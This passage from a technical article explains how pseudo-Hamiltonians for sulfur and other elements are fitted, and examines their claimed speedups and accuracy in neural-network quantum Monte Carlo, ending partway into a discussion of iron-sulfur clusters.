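The last term is a penalty for violating the lower bound, which requires $x=2r^2V'_{L^2}(r)$ to stay above −1:

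$$O_{\rm bound}=\int\big[R(x)-x\big]\,dr .$$

The function $R$ is a smooth ramp that returns $x$ almost unchanged where $x$ is well above −1 and levels off at −0.995 where $x$ is lower. The integral is therefore close to zero for an acceptable PH and grows with the size of any violation. In the earlier example of a collapsing wavefunction, with $V_{L^2}=-0.6$ Ha at one bohr, $x$ is −1.2 and the integrand is at least 0.2.

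The terms need weights because they measure different things. Suppose one orbital energy is wrong by 1% and the binding energy at one bond length is wrong by 1 mHa. With energies in hartrees, the orbital error adds 0.0001 to the objective function and the binding error adds 0.000001. With equal weights, binding-energy errors close to chemical accuracy would therefore have almost no effect on the fit. A very large weight on the binding energy could instead make the fit to the atom worse, and theory doesn't give the right balance.

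The inner loop minimizes $O$ with the Nelder-Mead method, which uses only the values of $O$, not its derivatives. With two parameters, the method starts from three trial points that form a triangle. It replaces the worst point with its mirror image across the opposite side, goes further in that direction if $O$ falls enough, and shrinks the triangle if it doesn't. With $n$ parameters, the triangle becomes a shape with $n+1$ corners. A search may take hundreds of steps, which is practical because Hartree-Fock calculations on an atom or S₂ are fast.

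### Choosing the weights by Bayesian optimization

Testing one set of weights takes much longer, because it requires a complete inner fit and CCSD(T) curves for two molecules. Multiplying all five weights by the same number doesn't change the fit, so only four ratios are independent. Trying just five values of each would take $5^4=625$ fits.

Bayesian optimization needs far fewer trials. It builds a statistical model of the results so far, uses the model to choose the next settings, and updates it with each new result. Each choice has to balance searching near the best settings found so far (exploitation) against trying untested ones (exploration).

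Fu and colleagues use a version called the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator (TPE), from the Hyperopt software library. Watanabe (2023), in *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator*, describes how it works:

1. Try a few settings at random and record the error of each.
2. Split all the trials so far into a better group and a worse group.
3. Estimate how densely each group covers the range of possible settings, by placing a smooth bump at every trial and adding the bumps up. Call the density of the better group $l$ and that of the worse group $g$.
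4. Draw some candidates from $l$ and test the one with the largest ratio $l/g$.
5. Add the result to the record and return to step 2.

*Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of a typical split, with the best 15% of trials in the better group. After 20 rounds, that would be three trials. Suppose all three had a weight near 100 on the S₂ curve, while the other 17 had weights from 1 to 1,000. The ratio $l/g$ would then be highest near 100, so the next trial would probably use a weight in that region.

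Bayes' theorem explains why the ratio is a good guide. If a fraction $\gamma$ of the trials is in the better group, the estimated probability that a new setting belongs there is

$$\frac{\gamma\,l}{\gamma\,l+(1-\gamma)\,g},$$

which always rises with $l/g$. For $\gamma=0.15$ and a ratio of 10, it is $1.5/(1.5+0.85)$, or about 64%.

TPE suits this problem because there are only a few weights and each trial takes a lot of computation. It does not guarantee the best weights, since Watanabe finds that it tends to search locally, and 50 rounds is few even for a method of this kind. However, the fit only needs weights that make the CCSD(T) error small, and the program measures that error in every round.

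This step only chooses the weights of the cost function, which are separate from the neural network's weights. It does not make the potential local, although the press reports call it "Bayesian localization".

### A shortcut to CCSD(T) accuracy

A PH that matches the ECP in Hartree-Fock theory may still differ from it once electron correlation is included. The final fit should therefore match CCSD(T) energies, but running CCSD(T) after every change in the parameters would take far too long.

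Fu and colleagues avoid this by assuming that small changes to the PH hardly affect the contribution of correlation to an energy difference. They calculate this contribution once, with the PH from the Hartree-Fock stage (PH₀), and subtract it from the ECP's CCSD(T) result:

$$\Delta E^{\rm target}=\Delta E^{\rm CCSD(T)}_{\rm ECP}-\Big(\Delta E^{\rm CCSD(T)}_{\rm PH_0}-\Delta E^{\rm HF}_{\rm PH_0}\Big).$$

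The final fit adjusts the PH until its Hartree-Fock energy differences equal these targets. For example, suppose the ECP gives an ionization energy of 380 mHa with CCSD(T), while PH₀ gives 330 mHa with Hartree-Fock and 376 mHa with CCSD(T). Correlation contributes 46 mHa for PH₀, so the target is 380 − 46 = 334 mHa. If the new PH gives 334 mHa with Hartree-Fock and correlation still adds 46 mHa, CCSD(T) will give the ECP's 380 mHa.

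Ichibha and colleagues used the same shortcut for transition metals. They justify it by noting that the difference between Hartree-Fock and CCSD(T) excitation energies is almost the same for different ECPs. But the extra fit did not always help. They compared the PHs from before and after the fit on atomic energies and on each metal's binding curve with oxygen. They kept the new version for chromium, iron, cobalt and zinc, but returned to the Hartree-Fock version for manganese, nickel and copper, mainly because the fit had made the oxygen curve worse.

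Their final fit corrected only the atomic excitation energies. For sulfur, Fu and colleagues also correct the S₂ binding curve, which should make it harder for the fit to become more accurate for the atom but less accurate for the bond.

The CCSD(T) reference energies depend on the size of the basis set, the limited set of functions used to build the orbitals. For the atomic excitation energies, Fu and colleagues repeat each calculation with three basis sets of increasing size and extrapolate to an infinitely large one. For the binding curves they use only the middle size, which Ichibha and colleagues had found sufficient. In their test on a molecule of cobalt and oxygen, the remaining error was below 7 meV (about 0.3 mHa).

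### Transferability

A pseudopotential is transferable if it stays accurate in surroundings not used to construct it. The fit for the sulfur PH encourages transferability by covering seven charge states of the atom and two quite different bonds, one between identical atoms (S₂) and one between sulfur and a metal (FeS). Good agreement with the ECP for S₂ and FeS is partly a result of fitting to them, so other molecules are a better test.

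The choice of fitting data can matter a lot for metals. For each metal, Ichibha and colleagues made five candidate PHs, which differed in the highest charge included in the fit, from +2 to +6, and chose the one that gave the best binding curve with oxygen. For chromium, all five were within chemical accuracy. For copper, the candidates fitted only up to +2 or +3 gave very large errors, and for zinc the five curves differed widely. The 50 automated rounds for sulfur replace part of this manual selection, though they vary the weights and not the set of charges.

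Ichibha and colleagues then tested the chosen PHs on two-atom molecules of each metal with fluorine, which they had not used at any earlier stage. The results were within or close to chemical accuracy. At the normal bond length, the largest error was 0.067 eV (2.5 mHa), for chromium and fluorine. Errors tended to grow at shorter distances, reaching about 0.1 eV (3.7 mHa) for copper. For manganese and fluorine, the all-electron calculation did not converge, so they compared the PH with the ccECP instead. The results are encouraging for these molecules, but they note that solids still need testing.

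### Ten elements so far

The new PHs are for phosphorus, sulfur and chlorine. Together with those for chromium, manganese, iron, cobalt, nickel, copper and zinc, they bring the number of elements with high-quality PHs to ten. For each element, the PH replaces the ten electrons of a neon core, leaving between five valence electrons (phosphorus) and 20 (zinc).

Extending the set does not require new quantum-chemistry software. In *High Accuracy Transition Metal Effective Cores for the Many-Body Diffusion Monte Carlo Method*, Bennett and colleagues designed their cobalt procedure to work with standard programs that accept only ECPs, partly so that others could apply it to more elements.

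Pseudo-Hamiltonians still cover fewer elements than ECPs. The ccECP family includes most of the lighter elements, and *A new generation of effective core potentials* (2023) adds selected lanthanides and other heavy elements.

The lower bound can be an obstacle even for an element that has a good PH. For nickel, Ichibha and colleagues found no acceptable solution when they fitted the atom's ground state, so they had to use a different arrangement of the electrons, only about 20 meV higher in energy.

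Fu and colleagues also point out that a good PH, like a good ECP, depends on accurate reference data from experiments or high-level calculations, which can take substantial resources to obtain. Any error in these data passes into the PH, as happened with sulfur's ionization energy. Fu and colleagues also think the fit could be tuned more carefully. Bayesian optimization automates the choice of weights, but people still choose the cutoff radius, the exponents of the correction, the atomic states and the test molecules.

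Fitting PHs would not be enough for lanthanides and actinides. Relativistic effects are stronger in these atoms, including spin-orbit coupling, the interaction between an electron's spin and its motion around the nucleus. Fu and colleagues say that QMC methods based on electron positions need further development to handle these effects.

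## How much faster the calculations become

The time a neural-network calculation takes is the time per training step multiplied by the number of steps. "Faster" can mean shorter steps, fewer steps, or less total computation to reach a given accuracy. Fu and colleagues measured step times and convergence on molecules made only of sulfur, and give one direct comparison of total computation.

### Time per training step

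Fu and colleagues timed LapNet on sulfur systems ranging from a single atom to S₁₀, using eight V100 graphics processors. They ran each system with all its electrons, with an ECP and with the new PH. For the larger molecules, a PH step was more than ten times as fast as an all-electron step. ECP steps took about as long as all-electron steps across the series.

For S₄, they also divided the time per step into sampling, kinetic energy, potential energy and the optimizer's update of the network. In the all-electron step, kinetic energy takes the most time because the network handles 64 electrons. With an ECP, the network handles only 24, but the potential energy takes the most time because it requires integrals over spheres. With the PH, the potential energy adds almost no time, and sampling and kinetic energy both take less time than in the all-electron step.

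The rough count used earlier for S₂ gives the same pattern for S₄. One unit is again the work per electron of evaluating the network once. The S₄ count also includes the 30 sampling moves between updates, each of which requires one evaluation.

| Work per electron arrangement in S₄ | All-electron | ECP | PH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 1,900 | 700 | 700 |
| Kinetic energy (with the $\hat L^2$ term for the PH) | 12,400 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
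| Integrals over spheres | 0 | 6,900 to 27,600 | 0 |
| Total | 14,300 | 9,400 to 30,100 | 2,500 |

By this count, the PH makes a step about six times as fast. The same count for S₁₀ gives a speedup of a little over six, less than the measured gain. The work per evaluation is counted as proportional to the number of electrons, but the actual work in the attention layers and determinants grows faster. Sampling rises from 13% of the work in the all-electron step to 29% with the PH, so a better sampling method would now save a larger share of the time.

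Fu and colleagues also plotted the step times against the number of electrons the network handles rather than the number of atoms. The PH and all-electron curves then nearly coincide, while the ECP curve is much higher. For example, S₈ with a PH has 48 electrons, as many as all-electron S₃, and a step should take about the same time for both. The PH therefore adds almost no work, and the speedup comes entirely from leaving electrons out.

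The charts in the 2025 preprint by Fu and colleagues have time scales that end at 40 seconds per step for the sulfur series and 4 seconds per step for S₄. At 40 seconds per step, a run of 200,000 steps would take about three months on the eight processors, and a tenfold speed-up would reduce that to nine days. At 4 seconds per step, the same run would take nine days, and a tenfold speed-up would reduce it to one day.

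### Number of steps

A run has converged when further training no longer lowers the energy noticeably. For S₄, Fu and colleagues compared the energy during training, smoothed over 2,000 steps, with the energy at the end of the same 200,000-step run. With the PH or the ECP, the difference fell within chemical accuracy after about 50,000 steps. The all-electron energy was still outside that range after 150,000 steps, and it fluctuated more.

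This suggests that removing the core reduces the number of steps needed to converge by at least a factor of three. The PH has no clear advantage over the ECP here, because both remove the same electrons. The team trained for 200,000 steps by default with every Hamiltonian, so its PH runs did not save time by converging earlier. A user would have to stop training early to save that time.

The test has two weaknesses. It measures the distance from a run's own last energy, which may still be well above the lowest energy the network could reach. The all-electron run was still improving late in training, so its real shortfall was probably larger than the plot shows. The learning rate also falls during a run, from 0.05 at the start to about 0.008 after 50,000 steps and 0.003 after 150,000, so a curve can flatten partly because the updates have become small.

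The same tolerance is also relatively much stricter for the all-electron run. The total energy of S₄ is about −1,590 Ha with all the electrons and about −40 Ha with only the valence electrons. An error of 1.6 mHa is therefore one part in a million of the all-electron total, but one part in 25,000 of the valence total. Some of the all-electron error comes from the cores and could cancel in an energy difference, so an atomization energy may have a smaller error than the slowly converging total.

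### Total computation for a given accuracy

The most direct evidence comes from HS, a sulfur atom bonded to a hydrogen atom and the smallest molecule in the team's accuracy tests. Fu and colleagues extended its all-electron training from 200,000 steps to a million. This took roughly 14 times as much computation as the PH calculation, but the atomization energy was still less accurate. All-electron training would therefore need more than about 14 times the computation to match the PH's accuracy for this molecule.

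The figure also gives an estimate of the step time. Training for five times as many steps accounts for a factor of five, which leaves a factor of 2.8 for the time per step. The speedup per step was therefore less than tenfold for this small molecule, HS, which has 17 electrons in total and seven with the PH.

For larger molecules, the two savings should multiply. If each step ran ten times as fast and the run needed a third as many steps, the computation would be 30 times as fast. This is an estimate, and it assumes that the user stops the PH run when it has converged. An ECP needs about as many steps as a PH and gives similar accuracy, so the PH's only speed advantage over it is the shorter time per step.

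The speedup also depends on how accurate the result has to be. A PH has a fitting error, such as the one in sulfur's ionization energy, that training cannot remove. An all-electron calculation has no such error, so it might be the only one of the two that could reach a target much tighter than chemical accuracy, even if slowly. The timings also leave out the work of fitting the PH, which is done only once for each element.

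### How the gain depends on the element

If the time per step grows as a power $p$ of the number of electrons, going from 16 electrons per sulfur atom to six makes a step $(16/6)^p$ times as fast. A power of 2.35 gives

$$\left(\frac{16}{6}\right)^{2.35}\approx 10 .$$

This is an illustration, with the power chosen to reproduce a tenfold speed-up. A power of 2 would give a factor of 7, and a power of 3 a factor of 19. The power also changes with the size of the molecule. The factor of 2.8 for HS corresponds to a power of only about 1.2, probably because part of the work in each step does not depend on the number of electrons. For very large molecules, the power should approach 4, the value Scherbela and colleagues derived for the determinants.

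With the same power of 2.35, the speed-up per step varies widely between elements and molecules:

| System | All electrons | Electrons with PH | Speed-up at power 2.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phosphorus, per atom | 15 | 5 | 13 |
| Sulfur, per atom | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| Chlorine, per atom | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Iron, per atom | 26 | 16 | 3 |
| Zinc, per atom | 30 | 20 | 2.6 |
| Fe₄S₄(SCH₃)₄ | 268 | 148 | 4 |
| Methionine | 80 | 70 | 1.4 |

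Each of the first five rows applies to systems made only of the element listed. Fu and colleagues report that the gains for phosphorus and chlorine are similar to those for sulfur, because the PH removes ten electrons from each atom of all three elements.

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the gain is much smaller for molecules made mostly of light atoms. Methionine, an amino acid, has one sulfur atom and 19 lighter ones, so the PH removes only ten of its 80 electrons. Even if good PHs existed for carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, they would remove just two electrons per atom. Methionine would then have a total of 54 electrons, and the speed-up would be about 2.5 times. Most drug molecules also consist largely of light atoms, so they are unlikely to show the tenfold speed-up given for sulfur.

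### The twentyfold figure for iron-sulfur clusters

For the iron-sulfur clusters, Fu and colleagues report a speed-up of more than 20 times, but they do not state what they compared the PH with. If they compared it with all-electron steps, the smaller number of electrons cannot alone explain the speed-up. Going from 268 electrons to 148 makes each step 4 times faster if the time per step grows as the number of electrons to the power of 2.35, and only 11 times faster if the power is 4.

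An ECP is a more plausible baseline. In wider timing tests, Fu and colleagues found that ECP steps were at least as slow as all-electron steps, especially for molecules with metals. By the rough count, the four-iron cluster with a PH needs the equivalent of 476 network evaluations per electron arrangement, for kinetic energy and sampling together. An ECP would add 12 evaluations for every pair of an electron and a nearby iron or sulfur atom. The PH is therefore about five times as fast if each electron is close to one such atom, and about 46 times as fast if the program evaluates the integrals for all 12 atoms. A factor of 20 is well inside this range, though it may also include a saving in the number of steps.

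The team also says that, with PHs on iron and sulfur, Fe₂S₂(SH)₄ takes about the same computing resources as the benzene dimer, two benzene molecules side by side. The network handles 72 of the cluster's 152 electrons, while the dimer has 84 electrons and no heavy atoms, so similar computing needs are about what one would expect from the electron counts. If Fu and colleagues meant LapNet's run on the dimer, which took 1,800 GPU-hours, the cluster would take about nine days on eight A100s.

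Larger clusters need more computation, which offsets some of this saving. The network models about twice as many electrons for the four-iron cluster as for Fe₂S₂(SH)₄, and the team trained it for 500,000 steps instead of the usual 200,000. The quick convergence of S₄ is therefore not a reliable indication of how long a strongly correlated molecule will take.

### The baseline for speed

All these figures compare one neural calculation with another. The baseline, LapNet with the Forward Laplacian, was already much faster than earlier networks, so the speed-up over the original FermiNet would have been larger.

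The figures do not compare the method with density functional theory (DFT) or coupled cluster. A tenfold gain makes larger molecules practical for NNQMC, but NNQMC still can't match DFT for speed. Fitting the sulfur PH gives some idea of the gap for small molecules. Each of the 50 rounds of fitting used CCSD(T) binding curves for two molecules, whereas NNQMC, as Fu and colleagues ran it, would need a separate training run for every point on every curve. Training one network on many molecular geometries at once can avoid these separate runs.

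Press coverage didn't say what the simulations were faster than. *Поєднано штучний інтелект та квантову хімію*, an article in the Ukrainian computing magazine Компьютерное Обозрение, describes them as much faster and less demanding of computing resources, but gives no number. Readers could easily assume the comparison is with the methods chemists normally use.

Fu and colleagues do not give total GPU-hours, so it is hard to estimate from the paper how much computing time a project would need. Newer processors would shorten the runs but might also change the speedup ratios. A small molecule can leave much of a large processor idle, and removing electrons from the molecule then saves less time.

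Competing methods also benefit from new hardware. Magyar Nemzet's *Magyar kutatók áttörést értek el a technológiai fejlesztésekhez nélkülözhetetlen számításokban* (2026) reports that DMRG calculations reached chemical accuracy with mixed-precision arithmetic, which uses less precise numbers for part of the work. Örs Legeza, one of the researchers, says this opens a practical route to using Nvidia's Blackwell processors, several generations newer than the V100, for catalysis and bioinorganic chemistry, both of which study iron-sulfur clusters.

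## Whether accuracy survives the simplification

For most of the sulfur molecules tested, Fu and colleagues report that relative energies were closer to the reference values with the PH than with every electron included. The PH replaces ten of sulfur's 16 electrons with a fitted operator, and because the new Hamiltonian only approximates the old one, accuracy ought to fall somewhat. Fu and colleagues call the improvement counterintuitive and attribute it to the way neural wavefunctions train.

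### How an approximate Hamiltonian can give better answers

Let $D$ be an energy difference, such as an atomization energy, and let $D_{\hat H}$ be the value that a perfect solution of the chosen Hamiltonian would give. The error of a calculation is then

$$D_{\rm calc}-D_{\rm true}=(D_{\hat H}-D_{\rm true})+(D_{\rm calc}-D_{\hat H}).$$

The first bracket is the Hamiltonian's error, and the second is the training error, which covers everything that keeps the network from the perfect solution, including its limited size. Replacing the core usually increases the Hamiltonian's error, but the result improves if the training error shrinks by more than that increase.

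Suppose an all-electron calculation has a Hamiltonian error of 0.5 mHa and a training error of 6 mHa, while the PH calculation has errors of 2 mHa and 1 mHa. The totals are 6.5 mHa and 3 mHa, so the PH calculation is more accurate. With a perfect network and unlimited training, only the Hamiltonian errors would remain, and the all-electron calculation would be more accurate. The argument for the PH therefore applies only to networks as people can train them today.

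Whether accuracy survives also depends on whether the core electrons cause most of the training error, which is not true of every element. Wang, Zhou and Wang (2024), in *Performance assessment of the effective core potentials under the Fermionic neural network*, trained FermiNet on the atoms from lithium to chlorine, with all the electrons and with several ECPs. From lithium to neon, where the core has only two electrons, the all-electron ionization energies were off by 0.44 mHa on average, or 0.13 mHa after a correction for relativity. With the ccECP, the average error was 0.74 mHa. The network could handle such a small core, so removing it made the results worse. A better network or optimizer might also be able to handle sulfur's ten core electrons.

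The core must also stay nearly the same when atoms form bonds, or removing it would discard some of the chemistry. Nearby charges can distort a core, an effect called core polarization. Wang and colleagues tested the size of this effect with eCEPP, an ECP that has a separate term for core polarization. For lithium hydride, switching the term off changed the bond energy by 2.2 mHa, which is more than the threshold for chemical accuracy. Neither the ccECP nor the PH fitted to it has such a term. The eCEPP set does not cover sulfur, so this test could not measure the effect for that element.

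Finally, removing the core helps only if the training errors in the core cancel less completely than the core energies do. In the calculations by Wang and colleagues, the all-electron energy of the sulfur atom was about 2.6 mHa above the best estimate for the non-relativistic atom. The ionization energy was only 0.65 mHa too low, so the positive ion's error must have been about 2 mHa, and most of the error canceled. The electron affinity was 2 mHa too low, which implies an error of about 5 mHa for the negative ion, so the cancellation was less complete.

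### What "exact" leaves out

The all-electron Hamiltonian is exact only in non-relativistic theory. Wang and colleagues cite relativistic corrections of −1.7 and −1.9 mHa to the energies needed to separate H₂S and HCl into atoms. Their own rougher estimate, based on Hartree-Fock, gives −0.8 and −0.5 mHa. If the larger corrections are right, even a perfect all-electron solution would miss chemical accuracy for both molecules. The PH includes the main relativistic effects through its fit, so even with unlimited training, the all-electron Hamiltonian would be certain to be more accurate only if it included relativistic terms too.

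The two kinds of error can also offset each other. Correcting sulfur's all-electron electron affinity for relativity increased its error from 2.0 to 2.7 mHa, so leaving out relativity had hidden part of the training error. A single accurate number is therefore weak evidence that a method works, and the tests need to cover several kinds of energy.

### The sulfur atom

Fu and colleagues first compared three calculated properties of a single sulfur atom with experiment. One was the spin gap, the energy difference between the ground state, which has two unpaired electrons with parallel spins, and the lowest state in which all the spins are paired. To keep the network in the intended state, they added a penalty to the energy for any mixing with higher-spin states.

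The PH and the ECP both gave almost exact values for the spin gap and the electron affinity, but had a noticeable error in the ionization energy. The all-electron calculation did poorly on the spin gap.

Wang and colleagues had found a similar split with a different network. Their results for sulfur, in mHa, were:

| Property | Experiment | All-electron | ccECP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ionization energy | 380.72 | 380.07 | 378.04 |
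| Electron affinity | 76.33 | 74.36 | 76.33 |

The pattern extends to the other elements from sodium to chlorine. For ionization energies, the average error was 0.89 mHa with all the electrons and 1.37 mHa with the ccECP. For electron affinities, it was 1.75 mHa with all the electrons and 0.72 mHa with the ccECP.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how tightly the electrons are bound. All the electrons in a positive ion are tightly bound, so the network describes the ion about as well as the neutral atom. The extra electron in a negative ion is loosely bound and has a very different wavefunction, which is harder to learn. With an ECP the wavefunction is smoother, and the same network described the loosely bound electron much better. Removing the core can therefore make the outer electrons easier to describe too.

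### An error inherited from the reference data

The ionization error comes from the gap between the CCSD(T) reference (378.9 mHa) and experiment (380.7 mHa). A pseudo-Hamiltonian (PH) that reproduced its reference perfectly would still be wrong by 1.8 mHa, slightly above the threshold for chemical accuracy. More training can't remove this error, because it only brings the network closer to the exact solution of the PH.

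The all-electron result in the table suggests that the problem is the reference data and the fit, not the idea of replacing the core. Wang and colleagues used no fitted potential for that calculation, and it came within 0.65 mHa of experiment. An accurate neural calculation of the atom could in principle provide better reference data for fitting the next PH.

Better reference data might not remove the whole error. With the ccECP, the computed ionization energy of 378.04 mHa is another 0.9 mHa below the CCSD(T) reference. Some of that may be training error, but Wang and colleagues suspect that fitting an ECP to describe highly charged ions as well as the neutral atom makes it less accurate for the first ionization. The PH fit includes sulfur ions with charges up to +5, so the same trade-off applies. The error also varies between potentials. An older ECP from Stuttgart differed from the experimental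 value by 1.35 mHa, and BFD by 3.26 mHa.

The effect of the inherited error on a molecule depends on how much charge sulfur gives up in it. In a molecule made only of sulfur, the atoms share their electrons almost equally, so much of the error should cancel.

### Breaking molecules into atoms

For a broader test, Fu and colleagues calculated atomization energies for a range of sulfur molecules and compared them with the W4 dataset. W4 values come from combining several very accurate coupled-cluster calculations, so they are theoretical rather than experimental. The PH reached chemical accuracy for most of the molecules, and its results were close to the ECP's and often slightly more accurate. Since the team fitted the PH to the ECP, that advantage is probably partly luck.

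All-electron results were worse for most of the molecules, and especially for the larger ones, S₃ and S₄. The definition of the atomization energy helps to explain why. For S₄ it is

$$D=4E({\rm S})-E({\rm S}_4).$$

The atomization energy of S₄ is four times the energy of a sulfur atom minus the energy of the molecule, so the errors cancel only if the error for S₄ is four times the error for the atom. Usually a network of fixed size does relatively worse on bigger molecules, as Pfau and colleagues found with FermiNet. Four sulfur atoms have about 2.4 Ha of correlation energy. If the network missed half a percent more of it in the molecule than in the separate atoms, the atomization energy would be 12 mHa too low. Removing the core electrons leaves much less correlation energy to miss.

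The ECP serves as a control because it removes the same ten electrons as the PH but uses a different operator. Both improve on the all-electron calculation by similar margins, so the improvement must come from removing the core and not from the particular form of the PH.

In the later version of their paper, Fu and colleagues extend the test to molecules of phosphorus and chlorine, using the new PHs for those elements. They conclude that elements in the same row of the periodic table as sulfur benefit in both speed and stability of training.

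The FermiNet calculations by Wang and colleagues provide an independent check for two small molecules. The table gives the energy, in mHa, needed to separate each into atoms.

| Molecule | All-electron | All-electron with relativity | Stuttgart ECP | BFD | ccECP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H₂S | 287.6 | 285.9 | 293.0 | 291.4 | 292.2 |
| HCl | 166.1 | 164.2 | 170.9 | 171.7 | 170.9 |

Different groups constructed the three ECPs in different ways, and the separation energies they give for each molecule agree to within 1.6 mHa. The uncorrected all-electron values are 4 to 6 mHa lower. Correcting them for relativity widens the gap to between 5.6 and 7.5 mHa, although Wang and colleagues, who treat the all-electron values as the reference, suggest that relativity accounts for part of it. A better explanation is that the all-electron network was imperfectly trained on the molecule, which would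 leave the molecule's energy too high and so make the separation energy too low. The ECPs could still share an error, since all three rely on the same frozen-core approximation.

### Stretching the bond in S₂

Atomization energies test a molecule only at its normal shape. Fu and colleagues also calculated the energy of S₂ at a range of bond lengths and measured the error in the shape of the curve. The usual measure is the non-parallelity error (NPE), the difference between the largest and smallest deviations from the reference curve:

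$$\text{NPE}=\max_d\delta(d)-\min_d\delta(d),\qquad \delta(d)=E_{\rm calc}(d)-E_{\rm ref}(d).$$

If the deviations at three bond lengths are 0, +3 and −1 mHa, the NPE is 4 mHa. Raising or lowering the whole curve does not change the NPE, so it works for Hamiltonians with very different total energies. For the plots, Fu and colleagues aligned the curves at 1.9 Å, close to the normal bond length. They used a multireference calculation as the reference, which is designed for molecules in which several electron arrangements matter.

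| Hamiltonian | NPE for S₂ (mHa) |
|---|---|
| PH | 2.4 |
| ECP | 2.0 |
| All-electron | 12.2 |

The ECP error is slightly smaller than the PH error here. Both are a little above 1.6 mHa, though an NPE of 2.4 mHa can come from deviations of only 1.2 mHa in each direction. The all-electron error is about five times the PH error.

The comparison partly depends on the fit, which used ECP calculations of the same S₂ curve. But the reference here came from a different method, and the ECP did well without being fitted to the PH's targets.

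Most of the all-electron error occurs between 2.7 and 3.1 Å, where the bond is about one and a half times its normal length. In this range, correlation is strong and S₂ crosses between triplet states, with two unpaired parallel spins, and singlet states, with all spins paired. When Fu and colleagues calculated the singlet curves separately, the PH and ECP results stayed close to those of NEVPT2, another multireference method, but the all-electron results again deviated beyond 2.7 Å.

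A constant error in the core energy cannot by itself explain this failure, because the core hardly changes as the bond stretches and such an error would drop out of the NPE. Either the core errors varied from one training run to the next or the all-electron network described the valence electrons less well. Noise from the core may have hidden the small energy differences between valence arrangements. The network might also have settled into the wrong state at some bond lengths, which longer training does not always fix.

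### Metal sulfides

The hardest of the small-molecule tests used five molecules, each with one transition-metal atom and one sulfur atom. Fu and colleagues considered all-electron training impractical for these molecules, so they compared the PH with the ECP, multireference coupled cluster and experiment. The PH results were close to those of the other two methods. For every molecule except zinc sulfide (ZnS), the calculated energy needed to separate the atoms was within the experimental uncertainty.

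Agreement within the experimental uncertainty can be a looser standard than chemical accuracy. Li, Fan and colleagues note that published measurements for the related metal oxides differ by up to 0.5 eV (18 mHa). Fu and colleagues chose sulfides with reliable measurements, but agreement with those measurements still can't rule out errors smaller than their uncertainty.

Fu and colleagues think the ZnS error probably shares a cause with the error in sulfur's ionization energy. That is possible, but the same sulfur PH worked for the other four molecules. Sulfur also tends to gain electron density from a metal, and the PH describes its electron affinity well. If the error comes from reference data, the problem may be in the zinc potential.

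FermiNet's value for zinc oxide was about 8 mHa too low, possibly because of incomplete training. But the CCSD(T) value that Li, Fan and colleagues cite for the same ECP is also too low, at 53.6 mHa compared with the experimental 60.8 mHa. CCSD(T) doesn't use a neural network, so training is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The ECP, the measurement or a weakness shared by both methods could be responsible, and any of these might affect ZnS too.

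### Was the all-electron network undertrained?

The PH's advantage in accuracy could partly reflect its faster convergence. All-electron runs converge more slowly, but they had no extra steps in the original comparison, so they may not have finished converging.

In the later version, million-step runs improved the all-electron results and brought them close to convergence, but they were still less accurate than the PH results, so the short default run does not fully explain the gap. For HS, the million-step run took about 14 times as much computation as the PH run. The PH is therefore the better choice for these molecules for anyone using this software with limited computing power.

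The longer runs don't show how accurate all-electron training could become with other settings. Their energies may have flattened partly because the updates had become so small. The default learning rate after $t$ steps is

$$\frac{0.05}{1+t/10{,}000}.$$

The learning rate is about 0.0024 after 200,000 steps and 0.0005 after a million. If the longer runs kept this schedule, taking five times as many steps increased the sum of the learning rates by only about half. The extra 800,000 steps could refine the solution, but they were less able to move the network out of a poor one.

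When Wang and colleagues used the same schedule with FermiNet in double precision, all-electron training became unstable for aluminium, sulfur and chlorine. The energy sometimes jumped, and part of the resulting error remained at the end of the run. They fixed this by making the learning rate fall two to three times as fast. LapNet may behave differently, but a schedule tuned for all-electron training could narrow the gap with the PH.

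The choice of optimizer could matter even more. Li, Fan and colleagues compared KFAC with Adam on scandium, titanium and vanadium atoms with an ECP. KFAC reduced the error to about 1% of the correlation energy in around 10,000 steps, and Adam was not close to that after a million. KFAC could likewise be weaker than another optimizer for core electrons, in which case we would learn little from a longer KFAC run about what all-electron training can achieve.

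Fu and colleagues used LapNet with the same network size and optimizer for all three Hamiltonians. The FermiNet results for H₂S and HCl suggest that the problem isn't unique to LapNet, but those calculations also used the KFAC optimizer. A stricter test would use a larger network and a separately tuned learning rate for all-electron S₄, try a second optimizer, and correct the atomization energy for relativity before comparing it with the PH result.

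## The test on iron-sulfur clusters

Each metal sulfide in the accuracy tests has only one metal atom. Iron-sulfur clusters have up to eight iron atoms, bridged by sulfur atoms. In living cells, these clusters transfer electrons, take part in chemical reactions and sense oxygen. Respiration, photosynthesis and nitrogen fixation depend on them. For these clusters, Fu and colleagues report their largest speed-up, more than 20 times, and their largest calculation.

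### Why the clusters are hard

An iron atom that has lost three electrons, Fe(III), has five unpaired electrons with parallel spins, one in each 3d orbital. In a cluster, the spins on neighbouring iron atoms can point the same way, point opposite ways or have an intermediate alignment. These arrangements all have similar energies because the iron atoms interact only weakly, mainly through the sulfur atoms. The 3d orbitals are also close in energy, which adds more ways to place the electrons.

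Hartree-Fock and the methods built on it start from one arrangement of electrons, but in iron-sulfur clusters many arrangements matter at once. In *Low-energy spectrum of iron-sulfur clusters directly from many-particle quantum mechanics*, Sharma, Chan and colleagues (2014) count about $10^{16}$ arrangements in even a minimal description of a four-iron cluster. They used DMRG to calculate individual energy levels of two-iron and four-iron clusters, and found 10 to 100 times as many low-lying levels as the standard model of these clusters predicts. They suggest that a cluster can switch between these levels during a reaction, which may be why cells use such clusters for so many purposes.

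These molecules have been difficult for neural wavefunctions too. *Transformer-Based Neural Networks Backflow for Strongly Correlated Electronic Structure* (2025) describes iron-sulfur clusters as still problematic both for networks that take electron positions as input, like LapNet, and for those that work with a fixed set of orbitals. Progress since then has been fast. Eurasia Review's *Seven Iron Atoms And The Real Test Of Quantum Advantage* reports that a team using an AI method called QiankunNet won the Gordon Bell Prize in November 2026 for simulating a seven-iron cluster from nitrogenase.

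### High-spin and broken-symmetry states

The smaller of the two test molecules is [Fe₂S₂(SCH₃)₄]²⁻. Two sulfur atoms bridge its two iron atoms, and each iron atom also carries two SCH₃ groups. Both iron atoms are Fe(III) with spin $5/2$, so the total spin $S$ can be any whole number from 0 to 5.

The usual description of such a pair is the Heisenberg model,

$$\hat H=2J\,\hat{\mathbf S}_1\cdot\hat{\mathbf S}_2,\qquad E(S)=J\,S(S+1),$$

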